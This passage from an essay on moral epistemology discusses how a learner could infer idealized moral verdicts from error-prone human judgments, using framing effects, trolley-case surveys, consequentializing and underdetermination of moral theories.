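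*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this literature, reports that several direct replications failed. Many of the early experiments were small. One that used word puzzles about cleanliness had 20 people in each group, while later tests of the same idea had more than 100. The review finds signs of severe publication bias and concludes that the evidence does not support a real effect. It also finds some publication bias in studies of order, but considers that effect probably real, at least for difficult cases. McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, which found that disgust had a weaker influence than many psychologists had claimed.

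Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls that researchers once treated priming and framing effects as evidence for the same view, that barely noticeable factors easily change people's judgments. The distinction matters for a learner with an error model, because correcting people's verdicts for disgust they happened to feel would mean correcting for an effect that may not exist, which could add errors.

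### Which differences are irrelevant?

The minimum error rate holds only if the two descriptions are morally equivalent. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". It could then be rational to choose the certain programme under the first wording and the risky one under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that expert participants presumably knew the numbers were exact, yet the effect was no smaller among them.

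A participant might also consider the two programmes equally good, because both save the same number of people on average. An indifferent participant can choose either programme, and choose differently on different days, without making a mistake. The minimum error rates in the first two rows of the table therefore hold only if one programme is better. The trolley comparisons avoid this problem because two acts deserve either the same rating or different ratings, but not both.

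Physical contact is a harder case than wording or order. Participants gave Push an average rating of 5.3 and Drop 4.5, so they considered it worse to kill someone with a shove than with a lever. Anyone who thinks contact is morally irrelevant will count at least some of these ratings as mistaken. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked whether it is morally better, worse or the same to harm one person in a personal, face-to-face way in order to help several others. About 60 per cent of philosophers said it was the same, a little over a quarter said it was better, and the rest said it was worse. The experiment measures how much contact influences the ratings, but we need a moral judgment to decide whether that influence is an error.

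### Verdicts under conditions that nobody has reached

Inconsistency proves that something has gone wrong, but a learner also needs to know what people would say if it were put right. This is a question about cause and effect. Let *y*(*x*, *c*) be the verdict that a particular person would give on case *x* under conditions *c*, such as a certain amount of information and time. The idealized verdict is the value of this function under ideal conditions:

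*v*(*x*) = *y*(*x*, ideal).

Researchers see each person's verdict only under the conditions that person faces. If they assign people to conditions at random, they can still learn how verdicts are distributed under each condition they try. If 60 per cent of an uninformed group and 50 per cent of an informed group condemn a practice, the information lowered the share by 10 percentage points, apart from sampling error. But no experiment can provide full information or perfect impartiality, so researchers have to extrapolate to those ideals.

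Suppose experimenters let randomly chosen groups study the facts about a practice for zero, one, two or three hours, and the shares who then condemn it are 60, 50, 45 and about 42 per cent. These results fit a pattern in which each hour has half the effect of the one before. They also fit a pattern in which the second hour has half the effect of the first, the third hour a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on.

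| Hours of study | Each hour has half the effect of the last | Effects shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 30.7% |
| 227 | 40.0% | 0% |

After three hours, the predictions from the two trends differ by less than a percentage point. Even with 10,000 people in that group, the standard error would be about half a point. Yet one trend levels off with 40 per cent condemning the practice, while the other falls until nobody does. A larger sample could distinguish these two trends, but infinitely many others would pass through the same four points and end at different percentages.

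Weaker assumptions about the trend give a range. If further study never makes people more likely to condemn the practice, and 42.5 per cent condemn it after three hours, the final share lies between 0 and 42.5 per cent. If we also assume that each hour has at most half the effect of the previous one, the range narrows to 40–42.5 per cent. Nobody can check that second assumption beyond the longest period tested, and it is most doubtful where a single discovery or argument might change many minds at once.

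### What reflection and information have changed

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study included a randomized test of reflection. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of each case, and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

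Reflection did not detectably reduce the effects of wording or order for philosophers or other participants, although the study was probably large enough to detect even a fairly small reduction. But reflection did change people's verdicts. Only 39 per cent of the reflective group gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Whether this change made their judgments better or worse depends on whether the cases really differ morally. The experiment identifies what these participants say after an extra minute of thought. Inferring what they would say after years of thought would require a strong assumption about how verdicts change with further reflection.

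Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give an example in which people lack information. In 1972 US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it shocking and unjust if they were better informed. The two philosophers say a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed this hypothesis. Such a study can confirm it for the facts it gives participants, but Marshall's claim doesn't specify how much people would need to know, and different facts might change their judgments in different ways.

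### Predicting corrected judgments

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg generalize Marshall's idea in their proposal for allocating kidneys. The proposal begins with a survey that asks which patient features should and should not influence the decision. In preliminary results, most participants accepted urgency of need and time on the waiting list as relevant and rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. Participants disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. They then choose between patients whose features conflict, or flip a coin if they see no important difference, and a machine-learning system builds a model that predicts each participant's choices.

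At this stage the model predicts the judgments people actually make. Further experiments would measure how various sources of error affect those judgments, so that the system could predict what people would say without the errors.

| Source of error | Proposed experiment or correction |
|---|---|
| Bias | Hide features that people consider irrelevant, then check whether, for example, black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney |
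| Ignorance | Give groups no information, or some, a moderate amount or a lot |
| Confusion | Describe each patient by three, six or nine features, or show more patients at once |
| Framing | Vary the order and wording, then predict what people would say if they had seen both versions |

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that they have not tested all of these ideas. For instance, hiding a feature may not remove its influence, because a postcode can reveal a patient's race or wealth. They would measure any remaining bias and subtract it. Unlike averaging judgments, this can remove a bias that everyone shares, provided that people recognize it as a bias when asked. If most people wrongly believed that a criminal record should count against a patient, the survey would classify it as relevant and the model would preserve its influence.

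Confusion is harder to correct. Suppose people give little weight to a patient's drinking when they see three features and much more when they see nine. They may be overwhelmed and focusing on something simple, or one of the added features may make drinking more important. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that confusion might not be easy to distinguish from this kind of dependence on context.

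The corrections for ignorance and confusion also conflict, because informing participants gives them more to keep track of. An ideal observer knows everything and is never confused, but no participant can be in that condition. To predict the ideal observer's verdict, the system would have to assume that the separately measured effects of information and simplicity can be combined, such as by adding them.

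Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that a surgeon consulting such a system in the middle of the night could be more confident if it agreed with her, and should reconsider if it didn't. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system learned from her own earlier judgments and may have inherited any bias the experiments missed.

### When intervention can expose a bias

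Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove when experiments can and cannot detect a biased person in a simple mathematical setting. In this setting, called a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. For example, a donor might give to one of two charities each month and then learn whether the grant helped. She chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which means she draws a plausible success rate for each charity at random from her current beliefs and picks the charity with the higher draw. She usually chooses the charity she thinks is better but sometimes tries the other. An observer sees her choices but not the results of her grants.

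A donor with a fixed bias recognizes a success as a success with probability *u* and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. If a charity's true success rate is *μ*, the rate she perceives is

*ν* = *uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*).

Take an extreme bias with *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.8.

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Rate the biased donor perceives | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 40% | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 60% |

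She will come to prefer charity B, although charity A is twice as effective. She can be compared with an unbiased donor who starts with the same beliefs but lives in a world where charity A really succeeds 40 per cent of the time and charity B 60 per cent. For each charity, both donors have the same chance of seeing a success, so their beliefs and later choices follow the same probabilities. By repeating this step, Biechy and colleagues prove that both donors are equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, however long the observer watches. For any method of guessing which donor is biased, the error rates for the two donors add up to 1, so the method does no better than a coin toss on at least one of them. In simulations that included a bias with the same values of *u* and *v*, trained classifiers were right about half the time.

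The other bias in the theorems is confirmation bias, which depends on what the person already believes. A donor with this bias recognizes every success, but the more she expects a charity to succeed, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes. She can keep choosing a bad charity for ever. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 users with this bias settled on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

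An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user's initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so she expects the option to succeed 5/6 of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects it to succeed 5/22 of the time, or 23 per cent, and will usually switch to an alternative that she expects to succeed about a third of the time. A biased user who has mistaken every failure for a success expects 21/22, or 95 per cent, and stays. In Biechy and colleagues' simulation of this case, 16 forced failures were enough for an observer to use the next choice to distinguish biased from unbiased users about 95 per cent of the time.

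But that bias was very strong. At the start of the test, the biased user recognized only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases make the two users' choices more alike, and in some simulations the observer could not reliably tell them apart within 600 rounds. Biechy and colleagues have not determined whether an observer could also detect confirmation bias just by watching.

Forced failures cannot expose every fixed bias. If *v* is zero, the donor overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure, so she reacts to a forced failure as an unbiased person would. This bias is fairly harmless when it lowers every charity's perceived success rate by the same proportion, because the ranking of the charities stays the same. The proof also holds when the bias differs between charities, and then her ranking can be wrong. Suppose she notices 40 per cent of the successes of charity A, which works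 abroad, and 90 per cent of charity B's. If their true success rates are 80 and 40 per cent, she perceives them as 32 and 36 per cent. She therefore prefers B, the worse charity, and forced failures will never distinguish her from an unbiased donor in a world where the true rates are 32 and 36 per cent.

The model leaves out much of human behaviour. Biechy and colleagues say that factors such as habits, changing goals, attitudes to risk and biases that vary over time might explain real choices. They tested their theorems on simulated users and language models, not on people. They consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for actual use, and say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes.

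A more basic limit is that researchers have no way to know when a moral verdict has failed, whereas the observer in the model knows that a forced failure is a failure. The method is better suited to the factual beliefs behind a verdict. If someone supports a harsh punishment because she thinks it deters crime, researchers could show her genuine evidence that it doesn't and see whether she accepts it. They could not use the same test on someone who thinks criminals deserve the punishment whatever its effects.

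### Different routes to different verdicts

All these methods assume that ideal conditions would yield a single verdict. Carlsmith questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*. Two versions of a person might learn all the same facts, read the same books and have the same experiences, but in a different order, and end up with different values. Chance influences people's values in a similar way in everyday life. In Carlsmith's example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians.

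In the trolley experiment, for example, everyone who judged Push and Switch had read the same two cases by the end, but the order of the cases still affected whether people rated them equally, even after extra reflection. A difference that lasts a few minutes might disappear after a year of study, but it might also grow if people look for arguments for the view they already hold.

If the route a person takes to ideal conditions affects her verdict, *y*(*x*, ideal) has more than one value, because "ideal" specifies only where she ends up. Randomizing the order of information would show how much the route matters under conditions researchers can create. If different routes led to different verdicts, even a perfect experiment that followed every route to its end would produce a list of verdicts, one for each route. This differs from partial identification, in which there is only one correct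 value.

Carlsmith considers the hope that the routes converge, so that the order of learning makes little difference. He also suggests that they may not need to converge completely. Few of a person's possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, for example, and someone might reasonably defer to whatever most of them agree on. Similarly, people use the word "bald" although nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. A learner could likewise report a verdict only when nearly all plausible routes lead to it.

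Different routes of reflection would probably all lead to the verdict that torturing a prisoner for amusement is wrong. On disputed questions they may lead to different verdicts, and someone who wants an answer must then decide which routes count. People's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict. Carlsmith points out that asking what they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to use the best one.

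## When do different moral theories fit the same judgments?

Researchers can measure how much a shove changes people's verdicts, but philosophers who disagree about whether shoving matters morally can accept the same measurements. Rival moral theories can fit the same judgments in three ways. In the table, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the idealized verdicts that two theories imply.

| Relation | Definition | Example |
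|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the sample | *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the same for every case in the data but differ for others | Both theories let a bystander divert a trolley from five people to one, but only one lets him divert it from one person to another |
| Deontic equivalence | *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the same for every possible act | Both theories forbid the same killings, but for different reasons |
| Compensating errors | *v*₁ and *v*₂ differ for some cases in the data, but each theory has its own error model, and the two pairs predict the same judgments | One theory requires pushing a man in front of the trolley and the other forbids it, and their defenders disagree about who is mistaken |

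### Agreement on the sample

On the *outcomes-only* theory, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. On the *lesser-harm* theory, a bystander may redirect a danger only if fewer people will die. Both theories allow a bystander to divert a trolley from five people to one.

*Switching Away from Utilitarianism* includes a case, "Equal Switch", on which the outcomes-only theory and the lesser-harm theory differ. The trolley will kill one workman unless John diverts it onto a track where it will kill a different one. The outcomes-only theory permits John to divert it because the two outcomes are equally bad, while the lesser-harm theory forbids it. The theories also differ on whether the bystander in the original case *must* divert the trolley, so a learner could distinguish them without a new case by asking whether diverting it is required.

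Surveys usually leave many kinds of case unjudged. Suppose cases differ in five yes-or-no features, such as whether the victim consented and whether the agent pushed anyone, which gives 32 kinds of case. Even if a survey established the correct verdicts for 12 of them, there would still be 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign verdicts to the other 20. Most of these match no theory that anyone would defend. Asking more people about the same 12 kinds would not eliminate any of them, but settling the verdict on a thirteenth kind would eliminate half.

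New cases can therefore break this sort of tie. A learner that needs only verdicts should try to break it, because it will have to give verdicts on cases outside the sample. The best cases to ask about are those on which the remaining theories disagree. But these are often strange cases, like Kamm's deadly tractor, and people's intuitions about them may be mostly noise.

### Rewriting a constraint as a ranking

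Deontic equivalence is a much stronger relation. Philosophers can produce it deliberately by *consequentializing*, which turns a theory that is not about outcomes into one that is.

In an example from Bernard Williams, a captain is about to kill ten innocent people but offers to spare nine of them if Jim kills the other one. A constraint against killing forbids Jim to accept, although accepting would save nine lives. To consequentialize this constraint, we need to rank the outcome of Jim's refusal highest.

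The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the usual steps. Philosophers first count the act itself as part of its outcome, so that an outcome can be worse because it contains a killing. This isn't enough, because Jim's refusal leads to ten killings and his acceptance to only one. They therefore let the ranking depend on who is choosing, so that Jim gives extra weight to killings that he commits himself. For example, let the cost of an outcome from person *i*'s standpoint be

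*C*ᵢ = *w k*ᵢ + *d*,

where *k*ᵢ is the number of people *i* kills, *d* is the total number of deaths, and *w* is the extra weight. The next table uses *w* = 1,000.

| | Jim accepts | Jim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| People Jim kills | 1 | 0 |
| People the captain kills | 0 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 1 | 10 |
| Cost from Jim's standpoint | 1,001 | 10 |
| Cost from the captain's standpoint | 1 | 10,010 |

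Jim's weighted total of deaths is lowest if he refuses, and the captain's is lowest if he kills no one. With this weight, the constraint stops applying when Jim's refusal would lead to more than 1,001 deaths. To make it hold however many deaths refusing would lead to, Jim can rank outcomes first by the number of people he kills and then by total deaths. Under that ranking, he should still kill one person today if doing so would stop him from killing two tomorrow. Some constraints forbid this too, and reproducing them would require a ranking that also depends on when he chooses.

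The general method is to rank the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. Similar methods produce other kinds of theory. For example, to make utilitarianism Kantian, one can say that the right act is the one that shows proper respect for humanity, and that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximizes pleasure minus pain.

Derek Parfit claimed that some leading theories agree without any such construction. In *On What Matters* (2011), he developed what he considered the best versions of three traditions. In these versions, Kantians follow the principles that everyone could rationally will, consequentialists follow those whose universal acceptance would make things go best, and contractualists follow those that nobody could reasonably reject. He argued that all three follow the same principles, and compared them to people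 climbing one mountain from different sides. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) notes that members of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view.

### Which properties matter, and how

A ranking records which acts are right but not why. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) separates these verdicts from the reasons for them by representing a moral theory in terms of which properties of the options matter in a given context and how those properties weigh against each other.

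Let *K* be a context in which someone has to choose, and let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in that context. Write *S* ⊵ *T* if the set of properties *S* outweighs or ties with the set *T*. An option is permissible if its properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option:

*R*(*K*) = {*x* available in *K* : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available *y*}.

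The function *R* contains all the theory's verdicts, which Dietrich and List call its *deontic content*. The relevant properties and the weighing relation make up its *reasons structure*.

In Jim's case, only the number of deaths matters under a theory of minimizing deaths. Accepting leads to {1 death} and refusing leads to {10 deaths}, so Jim should accept. Under a theory with a constraint, it also matters whether the person choosing does the killing. Accepting then leads to {1 death, killing by the chooser}, while refusing still leads to {10 deaths}. Any set that contains killing by the chooser ranks below any set that doesn't, so Jim should refuse.

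Moral theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. For example, ethical egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own interests, can be stated in two ways. One version makes Ann's welfare relevant when Ann chooses and Bob's welfare relevant when Bob chooses. Another makes the same property, the chooser's own welfare, relevant for everyone. Each person should do the same things under either version.

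Dietrich and List show that whenever a theory they can represent makes different properties relevant in different contexts, another theory gives the same verdicts using one fixed set of relevant properties. A learner with a perfect record of idealized verdicts therefore couldn't tell whether different things matter in different cultures or whether one thing, such as respecting local custom, matters in all of them.

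### Verdicts that resist a ranking

Some sets of verdicts fit no ranking of the options. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one, so those two must tie. Offered only the medium and the small slice, she must take the small one, so it must rank above the medium one, which contradicts the tie.

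We could redescribe the options, so that "the medium slice when a bigger one is available" and "the medium slice when it is the biggest" count as different options. Dietrich and List show that a ranking can always be made to fit the verdicts this way if each redescribed option occurs in only one context. They consider such a ranking uninformative, since it only lists the verdicts in another form. It would not help a learner use the verdict in one context to predict the verdict in another.

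Moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, raise a related problem. If a consequentialist theory's ranking is transitive and there are finitely many options, at least one option is outranked by no other, and the theory has to permit it. Campbell Brown concludes that consequentialists cannot accommodate dilemmas. Jamie Dreier replies that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway. Martin Peterson would allow a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is outranked by another. Brown denies that a consequentialist can use such a ranking.

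This dispute is about verdicts, so people's judgments bear on it. If careful judges said that every option in some case was wrong, a learner that considered only transitive rankings would have to treat at least one of those judgments as an error. It could avoid this by using Dietrich and List's representation. In their version of Jim's constraint, a set of properties that includes the chooser killing someone doesn't outweigh or tie with any set, including itself. If all of Jim's options involved killing someone, none would be permissible.

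### Gimmicks and explanations

Critics such as Robert Nozick have called consequentializing a gimmick, because anyone who knows a theory's verdicts in advance can build a ranking to match them, so the match is no evidence for the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection matters only to philosophers who believe the rewritten theory. Dreier thinks the original and the rewritten theory are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, so he can admit that the choice of notation is arbitrary. Philosophers who do believe the rewritten theory need an independent reason for its ranking. They usually say that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, so Jim should care more about not killing than about stopping the captain from killing.

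Another objection is that the rewritten theory explains things backwards. W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking a promise is wrong. Christopher Howard gives a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Intuitively, you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing. Howard argues that on the rewritten theory, you should refuse because you ought to prefer that you not be the one who kills, which seems self-indulgent.

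The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his reasoning fallacious. The victim's value may explain why you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her, and that preference may explain why killing her is wrong. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but the ranking then adds little to the explanation, because someone who accepts that the victim's value demands respect could conclude directly that killing her is wrong.

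### Underdetermination

Dietrich and List compare deontically equivalent theories to scientific theories that predict the same observations but explain them differently. Philosophers of science say that the evidence *underdetermines* the choice between such theories. Baumann later argues that underdetermination is the best way to understand both Parfit's results and those of the consequentializers.

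Baumann's main argument is that Dreier's comparison with temperature scales would be right if moral theories only had to give correct verdicts, but most philosophers also want to know why acts are right or wrong. A Kantian and a consequentialist who condemn the same lie still give incompatible explanations of why it is wrong. Baumann adds that his reading explains the long rivalry between the traditions, which would be puzzling if they had been one theory all along. Both arguments seem sound, though Dreier could answer that philosophers have argued over differences of notation before.

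Baumann argues that if two incompatible theories are equally believable, we should believe neither, and that even the best moral theory may have such a rival. He accepts that virtues such as simplicity and elegance may count in a theory's favour, but doubts that they will break the tie. Consequentialists see it as an advantage of their theory that it's never wrong to do what has the best outcome, and their opponents reply that the theory gives the wrong kind of reasons. Baumann sees no obvious way to weigh these claims against each other.

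In science, new data often distinguish between theories that once seemed equivalent. Baumann expects equivalence between moral theories to be more lasting, because they are supposed to cover all acts, including future and imaginary ones. If two theories imply the same idealized verdict on every act, then they predict the same actual judgments of those acts when combined with the same error model. People's opinions about *why* an act is wrong might favour one theory, but those opinions are a different kind of data and would need their own error model.

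Baumann also denies that agreement between theories makes their shared verdicts more credible. He argues that at most one of the incompatible theories can be true, and that support from a false theory provides no evidence. This goes too far, because a false theory can still be reliable. Engineers use Newton's physics to build bridges, although it is strictly false. But agreement provides no evidence when someone has designed one theory to match the other, as consequentializers do.

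### Does deontic equivalence matter if only verdicts count?

A learner that needs only verdicts usually doesn't have to choose between deontically equivalent theories, because they recommend the same acts. It must still check that the theories are equivalent.

Sometimes two theories give the same verdicts only because of a further belief. Suppose a religious thinker holds that right acts are those God wills, and that God, being good, wills whatever maximizes happiness. Her verdicts match a utilitarian's as long as she believes both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if she became convinced that God wills the torture of children, she would have to call it right, while the utilitarian would not. If a learner might revise its beliefs, it therefore matters which of these theories it has adopted.

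Two theories can also agree when outcomes are certain but disagree when they are risky. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to cases where people lack information. This requires assigning numbers to outcomes as well as ranking them. In the earlier formula, weights of *w* = 100 and *w* = 1,000 give the same verdicts in every case with certain outcomes in which the death tolls differ by less than 100. But suppose Jim can free all ten prisoners by a method that carries a 2 per cent risk of his killing one bystander. The expected badness of trying is 0.02 × 101 = 2.02 with the lower weight and 0.02 × 1,001 = 20.02 with the higher one. The badness of doing nothing is 10 with both. Jim should therefore try if the weight is 100, but not if it is 1,000. So the two theories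 are not deontically equivalent, and a learner could tell them apart by asking about risky cases.

### Compensating errors in the trolley cases

Suppose 80 per cent of people would divert the trolley, but only 20 per cent would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. One explanation is that using a person as a means is wrong and people make mistakes 20 per cent of the time in both cases. Another is that only outcomes matter and people overreact to pushing, which raises their error rate from 20 per cent in the first case to 80 per cent in the second. Both explanations predict the same answers.

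Unlike deontically equivalent theories, these two disagree about what to do on the footbridge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any set of idealized verdicts can be reconciled with people's judgments by some error model, but most of these models are absurd. Here, each explanation has reasonable defenders.

The measured rates are less clear-cut. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. The site asked what the bystander should do in Switch, in *Footbridge*, the pushing case, and in *Loop*, where diverting the trolley saves the five only because the one worker's body stops it. The table averages the answers across countries and compares them with two theories. The first requires the choice that leads to the fewest deaths. The second does too, unless that choice involves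 using a person as a means.

| Case | Chose to sacrifice one person | Mistaken if only outcomes matter | Mistaken if using a person as a means is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 19% | 19% |
| Loop | 72% | 28% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 49% | 51% |

Many people find it hard to say whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen. If the death counts as a side effect, the means principle requires the sacrifice there, and the 72 per cent in the last column falls to 28 per cent. The two theories then imply almost the same average error, 32 per cent for outcomes and 33 per cent for the means principle.

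On either theory, about half of the participants are wrong about Footbridge, so defenders of the means principle can't say that people judge the case well. They can say that approval falls by 30 percentage points between Switch and Footbridge because some people correctly notice a moral difference. Defenders of the outcomes-only theory will say that those people are biased.

Assuming that the majority is always right would narrowly favour the outcomes-only theory, because 51 per cent of people chose to push. If 45 per cent had, the same assumption would rule that theory out. A margin this small can easily depend on who took part. The participants were volunteers, and a third of them were young, college-educated men, by Awad and colleagues' estimate. Awad and colleagues also found that willingness to sacrifice varied substantially between countries.

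### Would new trolley cases help?

New cases can refute particular error models. If only outcomes matter and pushing is the sole source of bias, approval should be the same in Switch and Loop, since neither involves pushing, but it is 9 points lower in Loop. If using a person is wrong, Loop counts as using one, and people err at the same rate in every case, then approval should be the same in Loop and Footbridge, but it is 21 points lower in Footbridge.

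Both simple explanations fail, but their defenders can easily repair them by keeping the moral theory and changing the error model. Someone who believes that only outcomes matter can say that people overreact to using a person as well as to pushing one. Someone who accepts the means principle can say that people fail to notice that the worker in Loop is being used, and that a shove makes the use of a person obvious. If both sides may do this after every experiment, no set of judgments can distinguish the two theories.

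*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) measured these influences more carefully in a larger study, which recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries. The main analysis excluded about four-fifths of them, most often because they already knew such dilemmas. Participants rated the acceptability of sacrificing one person to save others on a nine-point scale. When the sacrifice required physical force, the average rating fell by 0.6 points in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in Southern ones. In the West, force mattered more when the victim's death was a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere.

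An aversion to force that appears in all three groups of countries probably has deep psychological roots, but that doesn't show whether it is a shared insight or a shared bias. Bago and colleagues caution that people who give a "utilitarian" answer needn't be following utilitarian principles. Other researchers use terms that assume an error model. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a farming community in Nicaragua, uses the word "biases" for the contextual influences that lead people to reject the utilitarian answer, although someone who accepts the means principle would consider at least some of those influences to be reasons.

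### Can the causes of a judgment show that it is mistaken?

The psychologist Joshua Greene has tried to settle the matter by studying how people reach their verdicts, distinguishing automatic emotional reactions from slower conscious reasoning. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. If people refuse to push because of an automatic aversion to physical force, perhaps their refusal deserves less trust than the calculation that five deaths are worse than one.

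In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) objects to arguments that use brain research to discredit only the intuitions that conflict with consequentialism. He presents their defenders with a dilemma. They may appeal to the emotional or evolved origins of these intuitions, but those origins don't make the intuitions false. Fear is also an evolved emotion, and people often feel it when they are in danger. Alternatively, they may say that the intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as a shove, but that is a moral claim that brain scans don't support. According to Königs (2018), Berker concludes that the most promising version of Greene's argument doesn't need the neuroscience.

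Greene (2010) replied in a work in progress, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, disputing Berker's account of the science. But even if Greene is right about the science, his evidence, like the juror's brain scans, could reveal a cause of the verdicts but not show that that cause was a bias.

Greene's later argument relies on the premise that people facing unfamiliar problems should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion, as Dale (2020) summarizes it in *Neurons and normativity*. The paper criticizes the notion of unfamiliarity in this premise. One difficulty is that a case can be familiar in some respects and not in others. For example, few people have had to stop a runaway trolley, but everyone knows what pushing someone is like.

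The premise does not mention pushing or outcomes, so it looks more neutral than the claim that force is irrelevant. It is plausible in fields like medicine, where doctors can find out whether their reasoning or their gut feeling was right. To check whether it holds for moral problems, researchers would need to know the right answers to some unfamiliar moral problems. Conscious reasoning also has to start from some judgment, and the calculation that favours pushing starts from the judgment that only the number of deaths matters, which is the point in dispute.

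Causal evidence therefore cannot separate the two explanations without a moral premise, or a premise about reliability that can't be tested without a moral premise. Berker's conclusion may still understate the usefulness of psychology, even if not of neuroscience. Someone who already considers physical force morally irrelevant can measure its influence on people's judgments and subtract it, as in the kidney proposal.

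For example, suppose that force is morally irrelevant, that Loop involves using the worker as a means, and that Loop and Footbridge do not otherwise differ in ways that affect people's answers. The 21-point gap between them is then due to force, and without its influence approval of pushing would rise from 51 to 72 per cent. The remaining 9-point gap between Loop and Switch is a bias only if using someone as a means is also morally irrelevant, which is a second, more controversial moral premise.

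For a learner that needs only verdicts, compensating errors matter more than deontic equivalence, because they let two theories fit the same judgments while giving opposite verdicts on Footbridge. The learner can still give a verdict on Switch, where both theories require diverting the trolley. On Footbridge, it has to choose an error model or decline to answer.

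## Which extra assumptions or trusted judgments would make the target learnable?

In the Footbridge case, the learner had to choose an error model or decline to answer. Further assumptions about people's errors can determine which model it should use. Suppose again that people condemn 60 per cent of a large collection of acts, and that they condemn wrong acts more often than innocent ones. The true share of wrong acts could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The table shows how far some stronger assumptions narrow this range, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

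| Assumption | True share of wrong acts |
|---|---|
| People miss at most 20 per cent of wrong acts and condemn at most 20 per cent of innocent ones | 50–75% |
| People never condemn an innocent act | 60–100% |
| People judge correctly except on a known fifth of the cases, and condemn 60 per cent of the rest | 48–68% |
| Error rates are the same for every kind of case, and people condemn 95 per cent of one kind and 5 per cent of another | 58–63% |
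| People miss exactly 20 per cent of wrong acts and condemn exactly 40 per cent of innocent ones | 50% |

### Limits on people's errors

A cap on errors is more informative if it applies to each act separately. If at most 40 per cent of people are mistaken about any one act, the majority is always right, so the learner knows every verdict. Data could easily refute this assumption, because an equal split on any act would violate it. If the cap is 70 per cent, the learner can rely only on majorities of more than 70 per cent, and no division of opinion would conflict with the cap. If 95 per cent of people wrongly approve of an act, both caps are false, but the learner cannot tell from the data.

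It may be easier to know the direction of people's errors than their size. People who profit from a practice probably judge it too leniently. If they never err in the other direction, the learner can believe their condemnations and should discount their approval. When slaveholders condemned a punishment as too cruel even for slaves, they were probably right. This assumption fails if people also condemn innocent acts, as many once condemned marriages between people of different races. Contradictions can reveal such errors. If some people condemn diverting the trolley and others condemn leaving it alone, at least one group must be mistaken, unless both choices are wrong.

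A learner might instead assume that people are biased only on certain topics, such as foreigners and animals. It could accept their verdicts on other topics and leave the suspect verdicts undecided, or infer them from principles fitted to the accepted verdicts, as Hanson proposed for health care. An experiment would refute the list of topics if it found that irrelevant wording changed people's verdicts on an unlisted topic. But it would miss an unlisted bias that stayed the same across wordings, such as a slaveholder's bias about slavery, which he would not have listed.

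If error rates are the same for every kind of case, agreement on clear cases limits the errors everywhere. If people condemn a fraction *f* of innocent acts and fail to condemn a fraction *m* of wrong ones, the share of all acts they condemn must lie between *f*, when every act is innocent, and 1 − *m*, when every act is wrong. So if they condemn 95 per cent of violent acts and 5 per cent of helpful ones, neither error rate can exceed 5 per cent, even for judgments about animals.

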